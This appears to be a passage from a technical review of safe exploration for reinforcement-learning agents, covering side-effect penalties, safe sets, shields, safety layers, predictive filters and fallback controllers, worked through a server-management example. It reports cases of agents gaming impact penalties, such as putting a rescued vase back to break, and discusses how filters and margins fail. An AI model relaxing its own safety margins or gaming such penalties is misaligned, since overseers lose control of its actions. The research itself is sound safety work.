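The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a hungry customer from eating it, because eating it would be irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. In another test, the agent rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.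 Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems, as long as the comparison included delayed effects.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. If the server's disk will fill up within the hour, the server will crash if the agent does nothing, and deleting an archive may look harmless by comparison. They suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline, but such a policy takes time to design and isn't always available. The step-by-step comparison can also discourage repairs. Suppose an agent opens a front door, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the full penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty.

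Penalising all change alike can make things worse. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of its waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. The designer can add goals that reflect what people value, but that brings back part of the list that the penalty was supposed to replace.

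Researchers also disagree about how to set the weight. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range may be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically, raising it after bad outcomes and lowering it after good ones, so that the long-run rate of bad outcomes stays at or below a chosen target. That might suit slow responses, but it is no use for a loss that must never happen.

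An agent will accept any side-effect penalty if the reward is large enough. The designers intend this, since an agent that makes omelettes, to use Krakovna and colleagues' example, has to break eggs. Such a penalty can therefore supplement a firm limit but can't replace one. The evidence from both original studies also comes from tiny grid worlds, and Krakovna and colleagues concede that their exact measure is impractical for anything larger.

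### During learning or only afterwards

A limit on damage can apply only to the finished policy or to every action the agent takes while learning. The side-effect experiments evaluated finished policies. Turner and colleagues' agent acted at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues' agent used the moves it had already made to estimate which states it could reach, so its estimates depended on trying actions, including harmful ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions another approach, which uses the order of observations to learn what is reversible. Vases go from intact to broken and never back, so an agent might be able to learn from existing records that breaking one is irreversible, without breaking anything itself.

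If the agent learns in a simulator or from recorded data, a limit on the finished policy may be enough, as long as the simulator or the data matches reality. On a live system, the limit has to hold from the first action. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, note that resetting a robot is expensive, hardware can fail, and some outcomes, including harm to people nearby, are irreversible.

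The need for safety during training affects which form of limit to choose. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by acting under a limit on average total cost, and only one comes with a safety guarantee during training. They also list eight algorithms for a fixed limit at every step, and seven of those have such a guarantee.

Even a guarantee during training may allow more damage than it seems to. Mestres and colleagues prove that if the first policy respects the limit, under certain conditions every later one will exceed it by at most a small margin, with high probability. The margin depends on how many trial runs the algorithm makes before each update. To keep the sampling error in the estimated violation rate to one percentage point, with a 0.1% chance of failure per update, their formula requires at least 166,000 runs each time. Under a 1% cap, about 1,660 of those runs could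 include a violation without breaking the limit. That is acceptable in simulation, where Mestres and colleagues trained their policies before transferring them to a humanoid robot and a small drone. The owner of a live server needs a cap on violations over the whole learning period, because a cap on each run does little to limit the total.

### A specification for the server agent

The owner of the server might fill in the specification like this. The figures are illustrative, and another owner would choose different ones.

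| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | One server for 30 days, or 43,200 actions. All limits apply from the first action. |
| Home state | Medium clock, default cache, scheduled jobs running, average response under 120 milliseconds. |
| Cost budget | 25 failed requests a day, without discounting. Unused budget expires at midnight. |
| Limits at every step | Clock speed within the manufacturer's approved range, processor below 85 °C, at least 10% of memory free. |
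| Wear | At most 40 hours at top speed in the 30 days. |
| Permanent loss | At most a 1% chance, over the whole 30 days, of losing a file that someone needs or entering a trap. |
| Return | At any moment, at least a 99.9% chance of reaching the home state within 10 minutes without human help. |
| Unlisted changes | A penalty for any change in the ability to run backups, restore files or serve each website. |
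| Baseline for that penalty | The actions of the fallback controller, a simple program that the owner trusts to run the server. |
| When a limit is close | The agent stops exploring, and the fallback controller returns the server to the home state. |

The daily budget of 25 failed requests is stricter than a limit of 25 on the daily average. If each of the agent's 72 random actions a day has a one-in-three chance of causing a failed request, the average is 24, which is within the limit, but about 35% of days would have more than 25 failures. Under the daily budget, the agent has to stop exploring early on those days. The budget also counts failures that the agent didn't cause, because the monitoring software can't reliably distinguish them from the ones it did. If the server normally drops 10 requests a day, the agent can cause only 15 more. On a day when a network fault uses up all 25, the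 agent doesn't explore at all.

Confirming the 1% limit on permanent loss by watching the agent would take far too long, so each of the eight actions needs some other justification. The owner can rely on the manufacturer's approved range for the clock, and on the memory limit and tests on a copy for the cache. Actions on background jobs are acceptable if the agent can't stop a backup. Deleting temporary files is harder to justify, because some programs keep the only copy of unsaved work in the temporary folder. The agent should start with the other seven actions unless the owner can rule that out or back up the folder first.

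## Starting from behaviour known to be safe and widening it

The limits in the server's specification apply from the agent's first action, before it has learned anything. The agent therefore has to start with behaviour that somebody already has reason to trust, and move away from it only as far as its measurements justify.

### Where a safe start comes from

The trusted behaviour can come from a simulator, from records of past operation or from a controller that already runs the system.

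An agent can crash in a simulator without damaging anything real, but every simulator leaves something out. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), Wendl, As and colleagues trained a policy for a racing car using equations that ignore how the tyres interact with the ground, then tested it using more detailed equations that include this. A policy that looks safe in the simple version may take corners too fast in the detailed one. To reduce this risk, the designer can state how far the real system might differ from the simulator and look for a policy that respects the limits in every system within that range. Wendl and colleagues approximated this by training on randomly altered versions of a task, such as balancing longer and shorter poles, and adding a penalty wherever the same action led to different outcomes across versions. This can protect only against differences within the range.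 If the server's simulator varies the traffic but contains no nightly backup, the agent will not have learned to handle one.

Records come from the real machine, so they do include the backup, and equipment that runs all year, such as a cooling plant, produces plenty of them. But they cover only the actions that the previous controller took. A learning program will still estimate the value of every other action, and some of those estimates will be too high by chance. Because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one that is overestimated. Suppose seven unfamiliar actions are all equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the seven estimates will then be too high by 0.68 on average. An agent on a live system would discover the error by trying the action, though it might crash the system. An agent that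 learns only from records can't correct the error this way. The usual remedy is to lower an action's estimated reward and raise its estimated cost, with larger adjustments when the records contain less information about it. Records also contain few accidents, because the operators were avoiding them, so a log without crashes is weak evidence about actions outside the log.

A controller that already runs the system needs no training, and its history is direct evidence that it works. García and Fernández start from such a controller. But its history covers only the situations it gets into itself. The server's fallback controller, for example, may have run for two years without trouble but never with a 12 GB cache. Once the agent has created such a state, that history is no longer direct evidence that handing control back is safe.

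### Keeping the cautious policy in reserve

Wendl and colleagues keep the cautious starting policy, which they call the prior policy, available throughout learning. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, checks whether

C + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d

C is the cost so far in this run and d is the cost budget. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the agent takes action a in state s and the prior policy controls the system from then on. The factor γᵗ discounts that forecast to the start of the run. The agent acts if the inequality holds; otherwise the prior policy takes over.

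Suppose the server has dropped 12 requests today, the daily limit is 25 dropped requests, and the agent wants to enlarge the cache. The model predicts six more dropped requests by midnight, and SOOPER adds four to account for the model's uncertainty. The owner's specification requires counting future drops without discounting, so the total is 22 and the agent may go ahead. If the server had already dropped 16 requests, the total would be 26 and the fallback controller would take over.

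The allowance for uncertainty comes from training several neural networks on the same data and measuring how much their predictions differ. The estimated cost of an unfamiliar action therefore stays high until the agent has gathered data about it. To gather that data, the agent practises inside the learned model, where it can do no harm, and earns a bonus for actions on which the predictions differ. A practice run ends as soon as control would pass to the prior policy under the rule, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. This gives the agent a reason to avoid handovers whenever it can safely do better by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high on the two tasks they report, because the agent never learned which actions trigger a handover.

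They prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run, including the first. The proof assumes that random disturbances follow the same normal distribution at every step and that the model's error ranges contain the true system. It also assumes that the system's behaviour, the reward and the cost change gradually with the state and action, within limits the designer knows. Finally, the prior policy must be safe in every system consistent with the designer's initial knowledge, and from every state it must cost no more than the best permitted policy would. This last condition would be hard for the server's fallback controller to meet, because it would have to handle every state the agent could create as safely as the best permitted policy.

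A second theorem bounds the total regret after N runs to at most about Γ^3.5 × √N, where Γ measures how much the runs could reveal about the system. The average regret per run therefore shrinks towards zero if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does for very smooth systems. Some earlier methods guaranteed only a good final policy and put no limit on poor performance during learning.

On five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the training version, SOOPER kept the average cost within the limit throughout learning. Its reward was at least as high as that of any other method that stayed within the limit. It also worked with a prior policy trained on two million recorded steps, and on a task where the agent saw only small greyscale images. It stayed within the limit when actions, which range from −1 to 1, were off by up to 0.25, although such errors break the assumption about disturbances.

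In the most realistic test, a remote-controlled racing car making 60 control decisions a second had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in steering and in measuring its position. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward while keeping the average cost within the limit across five repetitions. Wendl and colleagues had similar success when they repeated the test with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. A simulator-trained policy had done that driving, so this version also depended on a simulator.

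The prior policy kept the agent safe and also helped it learn. In a simulated navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal and compared a prior policy trained on the larger goal with a fallback that only braked. The brake kept the agent within the safety limit, but the agent learned more slowly. Agents that had either kind of fallback but learned their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 runs.

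The limit on the car applies to average cost, and a limit of this type doesn't rule out a rare permanent loss on the server. The car's cost for hitting a tyre rises with its speed, so it can touch a tyre gently and stay within the limit. Somebody also returned the car to a starting position after every run, whereas the server has one continuous run of 30 days. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limiting the chance of entering particular states as open problems.

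### Growing a set of safe settings

When an agent only has to choose a setting, such as a cache size, it can keep a safe set of settings that are predicted, with a stated confidence, to stay within the limits. It tries only settings from that set and uses the measurements to enlarge it. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this type.

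SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at an untried setting from measurements at similar ones. It also gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is small near measured settings and grows with distance. In its simplest form, the rule is to try a setting only if

predicted safety − k × standard deviation ≥ threshold

where k sets the size of the margin. Suppose the owner gives each cache size a safety score, and 0.5 is the lowest acceptable value. With k = 2, the agent may try a 5 GB cache with a predicted score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, because 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It may not try a 9 GB cache with a predicted score of 0.9 and a deviation of 0.25, because 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The larger cache looks better on average, but the agent knows too little about it. After measurements at 6 and 7 GB, the prediction for 9 GB might fall to 0.85 and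 its deviation to 0.15. The result is then 0.55, and the agent may try it.

The original version also uses a limit on how steeply the safety score can change. If the score at 5 GB is at least 0.6 and can fall by no more than 0.05 per gigabyte, every size up to 7 GB must score at least 0.5. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped this limit and relied on the predictions alone, as in the example above.

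Within the safe set, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best and settings near the edge whose measurement might enlarge the set. It picks whichever is most uncertain. In simulations by Sui and colleagues, a simpler agent that always took the safe setting with the highest optimistic estimate sometimes got stuck because it ignored poor settings at the edge that led to better ones. On recorded data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt covered much of the set it could safely reach and very rarely chose a harmful stimulation, while an unrestricted method soon chose one.

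Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually comes close to the best one it can safely reach. But the proof needs a far larger margin than two standard deviations. It uses k = √β, with

β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ)

B limits how complicated the unknown function can be, γ is how much the agent can learn about it from t measurements, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With B = 1, γ = 5, t = 100 and δ = 1%, k is about 1,080. With that margin the agent would hardly ever leave its starting point, so people who use SafeOpt choose a smaller k.

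Another obstacle is that the original method checks every combination of settings on a grid. For TuxBot's 41 Linux settings, with ten values each, the grid would have 10⁴¹ points. The computation needed for the usual Gaussian process update also grows with the cube of the number of measurements. At one measurement a minute, an update after 30 days takes about 27,000 times as much computation as one after the first day, unless the agent discards old data.

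### Getting there and back

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can switch straight to any setting and back, which isn't true of many systems. Suppose the server can enlarge its cache in place, but has to copy the contents before shrinking it, which briefly takes extra memory. A 12 GB cache might leave 15% of memory free, well within the owner's limit, but the agent shouldn't choose it if the copy would use up that 15%.

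SafeMDP, from *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016), handles this by adding two conditions to the safety threshold: a new state must be reachable through safe states, and a safe route must lead back to the previous safe set. This takes less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safe policies, because SafeMDP assumes the map of possible moves is known and has to learn only which moves are safe.

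Turchetta and colleagues tested it on a simulated Mars rover, using real terrain of 120 by 70 metres in one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the limit at 25 to leave some room for error. The area contained a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. They also ran versions with parts of the method missing:

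| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No requirement of a way back | Soon stuck with no safe route onwards |
| No safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |
| No preference for moves that enlarge the safe set | Stayed safe but explored only a small part |

The rover therefore needed both the threshold and the way back. However, the researchers had to tune the model's parameters to get both safe behaviour and good coverage, which would not be possible beforehand for a rover on a new planet. They also replaced the theorem's margin with a fixed one.

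SafeMDP also assumes that every move goes as planned. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, drop that assumption for robots that may skid on sand or push objects of unknown weight. In their version for grids, the agent may make a move only if every place it might end up is safe and has a safe way back, even if later moves also go wrong. They tested this with a simulated robot that moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. In other simulations, a robot moved through continuous space, and a robot arm had to push past containers without tipping any of them more than about 18 degrees. The comparison method did not account for the randomness of the moves when planning.

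| Simulated test | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Comparison | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous space, 425 trials | Comparison | 42% | 50% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70% | 7% |
| | The same, with a shrinking margin | 88% | 10% |
| Containers, 55 trials | Comparison | 36% | 51% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less randomness assumed | 82% | 4% |
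| | The same, more randomness assumed | 76% | 0% |

Accounting for randomness clearly helps, but the rows with no violations come from few trials. With 55 trials and no accident, the true rate could still be about 5%. In continuous space the method no longer requires a way back, and about 23% of robots neither reached the goal nor broke the limit. The shrinking margin was meant to help robots that got stuck, by cutting the margin by 1% each time a robot found nowhere new to go, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations. More robots then reached the goal, but more also broke the limit. The owner of a live system should be wary of this option, because the agent relaxes its own safety rule when that rule allows no new moves.

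Shinde and colleagues also ran the container task on a real robot arm with a spatula, using Pringles cans filled with different amounts of rock and foam. The arm got past the cans in an easy and a hard layout without tipping any too far, while a controller that went straight for the goal knocked cans over. These runs show that the method can work on hardware, but they don't give a failure rate, and a controller that ignores safety is a weak baseline.

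### How the expansion goes wrong

All these methods assume that similar settings have similar effects, and that the designer knows roughly how similar. These assumptions often fail in computer systems. As a cache grows, response times may hardly change until memory runs out, and then jump a hundredfold. A model fitted to measurements from before the jump will give it a low probability.

A margin of two standard deviations can fail even on smooth functions. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with this margin and a correct limit on the steepness of a test function, and it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs. One reason is that the margin has to be large enough for every setting at once. If the model is right, a single prediction is more than two standard deviations too high about 2.3% of the time, but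 the chance of at least one such error among 20 independent predictions is 37%. Another reason is that the model's standard deviations do not by themselves account for how complicated the true function might be.

Newer formulas give valid margins that are often not much larger than those from the usual rules of thumb, but they still need a limit on the function's complexity. According to *PACSBO* (2024), setting this limit too high makes the agent overcautious, and setting it too low may lead to unsafe trials. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that engineers currently have no way to derive the limit from what they usually know about a system.

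Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety only on a limit on steepness, which an engineer can interpret as, for example, the most that one more gigabyte of cache could slow the server. They warn against estimating this limit from trials on the live system, since those trials would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates a deliberately high complexity limit from the data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Whatever the method, the owner can check the model against new measurements. If well over one in 20 fall more than two standard deviations from the model's prediction, the model is too confident and the agent should stop expanding. A sudden jump may cause damage before this check detects a problem.

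The system can also change, but in SafeOpt and SafeMDP a setting that enters the safe set never leaves it. If dust slowly blocks the server's fan, a clock speed that was safe in January may overheat the processor in July, and the agent will go on using it. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) adds an allowance for change over time to the safety estimate. If the minimum safe score is 0.5, a setting that scored at least 0.6 and whose score can fall by 0.01 a day stays in the safe set for ten days and then needs new evidence. Worse results from a familiar setting are a sign that the system has changed.

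The agent can't begin expanding without a safe starting point. If the model has no data, it might predict a score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every setting. Two standard deviations below that prediction is −2, far below the threshold of 0.5, so the agent isn't allowed to try anything. This is the right outcome, because the agent would otherwise be guessing. Vouching for a starting point that isn't safe is more dangerous, because the agent will treat it as proven and explore around it. The owner should measure the home state under normal load before letting the agent change anything.

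Finally, the safe set may never grow to include the best setting. Suppose a server runs well with a 4 GB cache and even better with 8 GB, but a bug makes it drop requests at around 6 GB. An agent that starts at 4 GB will stop expanding its safe set near 6 GB and never try 8 GB. The proofs for SafeOpt guarantee only the best setting that the agent can reach through safe ones. Expansion can also stop too early if the agent measures only to locate the best setting within its safe set. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes how such an agent can stop measuring near the edge of the set, even when a better setting lies beyond it.

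In either case the safe set stops growing and performance levels off. The same happens when the agent has found the best setting, so the agent can't tell from its own data which has occurred. The owner can find out by testing 8 GB on a copy of the server. If it works there, the agent can use it as a second starting point, provided the server can switch from 4 GB to 8 GB without running at 6 GB in between.

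## Checking each action before it runs

A safe set describes where the agent may go, and an action filter enforces it by checking each action the agent proposes. The filter passes the action, alters it or blocks it. If no safe version of the action exists, a fallback controller takes over. Some filters hold an action until a person approves it, and others block shell commands, but most of the research concerns automatic filters for physical machines.

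A filter doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so an owner can replace the agent and keep the filter. The filter only has to keep the system safe, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that this is generally easier than controlling the system optimally.

Checking only the next moment is often not enough because, as with the gas turbine, a system can look healthy when it is already too late to prevent failure. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, therefore base safety on sets of states from which a controller can stay within the limits indefinitely. Filters differ in how they deal with this problem and in what their designers must know about the system:

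| Filter | What the designer must supply | What happens to an unsafe proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | A formal rule and a simplified model of everything the system might do | The shield removes it from the agent's choices or replaces it |
| Linear safety layer | Records of single actions and the measurements that followed | The layer makes the smallest change that should meet the limit |
| Predictive filter | A model that can predict several steps ahead, and a small set of states known to be safe | The filter picks the nearest action that leaves a way back |
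| Learned recovery policy | Examples of failure, or a simulator to fail in | The recovery policy takes over until the danger has passed |

### A shield built from a formal rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter every second, and up to 1 litre a second may leave. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres may therefore enter before an open valve can close again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

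A program works out the number 93 from the rules and the ranges for inflow and outflow that the designer supplies. The designer writes the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step". The program treats the problem as a game in which the tank makes the worst possible move each time. It finds every state from which the controller can keep to the rules forever, and the shield allows any action that is certain to lead to one of those states. The game for the tank has 602 states. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, because the agent can learn that safely by trial and error.

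A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. The server agent has only eight actions, so a list would work well. Suppose enlarging the cache takes 3 GB and can't be interrupted, other programs might claim up to 1 GB meanwhile, and 4 GB must always stay free. The shield then leaves "enlarge the cache" off the list whenever less than 8 GB is free. Estimating how much the other programs might claim is the hard part. If one of them can claim 5 GB, the shield can no longer guarantee that 4 GB stays free.

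### A linear safety layer

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, introduced the safety layer for systems such as data-centre cooling, where actions are amounts rather than choices from a list. Their method learns from records how each part of an action affects a measurement. For a temperature, the prediction is

predicted temperature = c + g·a

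Here c is the temperature before the action, a is the action as a list of numbers, and g is a list of sensitivities, one for each number in a. The product g·a is the sum of each number in a multiplied by its sensitivity. A small neural network calculates g from the current state, so the sensitivities can differ between a hot day and a cold one.

If the agent proposes action μ and the temperature limit is C, the layer looks for the closest action that meets the limit:

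minimise ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g·a ≤ C

If μ already meets the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, where c + g·a = C. The shortest way to that boundary is at a right angle to it, which is the direction of g, so the answer has the form a = μ − λg for some number λ. Substituting this into c + g·a = C gives

λ = (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g)

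Suppose the server agent can now change two things by any amount: the clock speed, in units of 100 MHz, and the background jobs' share of the processor, in units of 10 percentage points. The processor is at 70 °C, and the owner has set the layer's limit at 75 °C, below the firm limit of 85 °C. The sensitivities are (2, 1), in °C per unit. The agent proposes (4, 1), or 400 MHz more clock speed and 10 points more for the jobs. The predicted temperature is 70 + 2×4 + 1×1 = 79, which is 4 degrees too high. So λ = 4 / (2² + 1²) = 0.8, and the layer cuts the action to (4 − 1.6, 1 − 0.8) = (2.4, 0.2). The new prediction is 70 + 4.8 + 0.2 = 75. The clock takes the larger cut because it has more effect on the temperature.

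The formula works only if at most one limit requires a correction. Suppose the server also has 20 jobs waiting, may have at most 15, and clears 5 for each unit of processor share. The original proposal meets this second limit exactly, but the corrected one leaves 19 jobs waiting. The closest action that meets both limits is (2, 1), which the formula can't produce. Dalal and colleagues suggest solving the full problem with a standard optimisation program, or trying each combination of limits in turn if there are few. Another option they suggest is to train one model on a combined measurement, such as the distance to the nearest of several walls. If no action meets every limit, the fallback controller has to act.

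They tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. The agent never broke a limit in any of ten training runs per task, and it learned faster than without the layer. Agents that only received a penalty near the walls kept hitting them. But the layer had first learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended whenever the agent broke a limit. Random actions could damage a live server, so its owner would need to train the layer on existing records instead. The layer also checks only one step ahead, so it relies on a safety margin to deal with momentum.

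### A filter that plans a way back

Suppose that on a hot day the processor warms by 4 degrees a minute at top speed, by 2 degrees a minute one step below that, and not at all at the medium clock. The agent can change the clock by one step a minute. At 80 °C and one step below top speed, it proposes top speed. A filter that checks only the next minute predicts 84 °C and allows the change. But the processor must then spend another minute one step below top speed before it can drop to the medium clock, and by then it has reached 86 °C. A predictive filter would block the change at 80 °C and allow it only below 79 °C.

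At every step, Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal, stays within the limits, and ends in a small set of states where a simple controller is known to be safe. If the search succeeds, the filter carries out the first action and keeps the rest of the plan. If it finds no new plan at the next step, it can follow the old one to those safe states. Predictions get less accurate further ahead, so the filter tightens the limits for later steps. If the temperature limit tightened by 1 degree per minute, the server could go to top speed only from below 77 °C.

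Planning takes time, and a robot may have only a few milliseconds for it. A faster variant simulates what would happen if a fixed fallback controller took over after the proposed action. Engineers can also do most of the computation beforehand. Reachability analysis computes the set of safe states on a grid, but with 100 values for each of six variables, the grid has 10¹² points. A control barrier function gives each state a safety margin and limits how fast the margin may shrink. If the margin may shrink by at most a fifth per minute, a server 10 degrees below its limit may warm by at most 2 degrees in the next minute. According to Schoellig and colleagues, a suitable function is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

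*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that filters that rely on a fallback manoeuvre often check whether the manoeuvre would work, but not whether the agent could safely continue with its own policy. The server agent could therefore run close to the limit all day, with only the fallback controller preventing a crash.

### A learned recovery policy

If nobody can write down a model of the system, the filter can learn from failures. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to estimate the risk that an action will lead to a violation, and a separate recovery policy to reduce that risk. When the estimated risk of the agent's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The estimate discounts later failures, so it understates their risk.

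Both networks need examples of violations before the agent starts. The researchers produced these deliberately, for example by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull out a block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. On a real surgical robot that learned from camera images to avoid obstacles, the method achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the risk estimate had detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't prevent the failure.

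The fallback's failure rate therefore matters. Suppose the server's fallback controller takes control ten times a day and fails to save the system once in every 1,000 takeovers. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one failure is 26%. If each failure meant a permanent loss, meeting the owner's 1% limit would require a failure rate of about one in 30,000.

### Learning to walk on a real robot

Legged robots are a hard test because they fall over easily. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, trained a real four-legged robot with a recovery controller that took over when the robot's body was too high or too low, tilted more than about 15 degrees, or moved sideways or rolled too fast. In the full method, the learning policy regains control only when a simplified physical model predicts that it would not soon cause trouble again. The robot's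 computer was too slow to run this check, so each recovery on the real robot lasted a fixed one second instead. The researchers also replaced their learned recovery policy with a conventional controller tuned in simulation, because it worked better on the real robot.

Yang (2022), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, gives the number of falls in the hardest task as four. The other results come from both accounts:

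| Task | Training data | Falls | Steps under recovery control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk using less energy | 45 minutes | 0 | 20%, falling to almost 0% |
| Walk with the feet close together | 29 minutes | 0 | 6.8% in the first round |
| Balance on two legs | 28 minutes | 4 | 82.5%, falling to 67.5% |

The robot learned to walk with 34% less energy than its standard trot, and to place its feet 40.9% closer together. It had practised the balancing task in simulation first. With learning methods that had no recovery controller, the robot fell within the first ten trials. This is good evidence that a filter can make learning on real hardware practical, though the test times were short. No falls in 74 minutes of walking is still consistent with a true rate of one fall every 25 minutes.

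### How interventions distort learning

A filter also changes the data that the agent learns from. Many algorithms, including PPO, assume that the policy they are improving chose every action in the record. Suppose the server agent raises the clock until the fallback controller takes over and lowers it, and the next few minutes go well. Recording those minutes as the agent's own work gives it credit for the fallback's decisions. Statisticians usually correct for this by reweighting each action according to how likely each policy was to choose it. This correction fails if the fallback always picks one exact setting, because then there is no probability density to divide by.

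Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, published a method in July 2026 that avoids this division. PPO adjusts the policy's parameters in a direction called the policy gradient. Their version of it is

average of [ sum over the agent's own steps of ∇ log π(a|s) ] × R

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, ∇ gives the direction to change the parameters to make that choice more likely, and R is the total reward for the run. The formula leaves out the fallback's actions but keeps the rewards that followed them, so poor rewards during a takeover still count against the choices that led to it. If the agent acts for six minutes and the fallback for the next three, the update uses only the agent's six choices but the rewards from all nine minutes. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for the combined performance of agent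 and fallback, as long as the fallback doesn't change during training and the rule for taking over depends only on the state.

The complete method adds two steps. When a state triggers a recovery, the method calculates that state's value from what actually happened next, whereas PPO would use a learned estimate. It also trains the agent to imitate the recovery controller, but only in recoveries that succeeded. On one of the robots, removing the bias without these steps gave the lowest reward of any version.

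The researchers compared SafeExplorer with standard PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each:

| Simulated robot | Average falls, PPO | Average falls, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

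SafeExplorer's reward matched or exceeded PPO's in all three cases. The last column is fairer for someone starting without a recovery controller, because it includes the falls that occurred while the recovery controllers were learning. Judging by the table, there were roughly 18,000 such falls for Ant. An owner who already has a reliable fallback controller, or who reuses one for many agents, comes closer to the larger reductions.

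Daneshmand and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a safe region designed by hand for each robot and a recovery controller trained in advance, and that this controller can fail. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall. On a two-legged robot, recovery controllers that were too weak led to about three times as many falls as having none. The researchers recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before training an agent with it. All their results come from simulation, and they don't claim the method is practical on real hardware.

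### When the filter's model is wrong

The most serious objection to filters is that they are only as reliable as their models. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. If a disturbance pushes the server to 86 °C, for example, the filter cannot find a plan that stays below 85 °C. They propose a second planning problem that always has a solution, because it penalizes breaking the limit instead of forbidding it. Its solution steers the system back to where the original filter works.

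Setting the layer's limit below the firm limit also helps when the model is wrong. Suppose the clock's true sensitivity in the earlier example is 3, not 2. The corrected action then heats the processor to 77.4 °C, which is above the layer's limit of 75 °C but still below the firm limit of 85 °C. The error would also show up in the measurements, so the owner could correct the model before the error caused damage.

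Learned filters need more caution. *FAITH* (2026) notes that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its theoretical guarantee doesn't cover the controller that actually runs. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, compared two filters on a simulated car. One relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through. The other simulated the fallback policy after each proposed action and checked that the car could reach a known safe state, in this case a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Designers of a live system should prefer the second kind of check where they have a good simulator and a clearly safe state.

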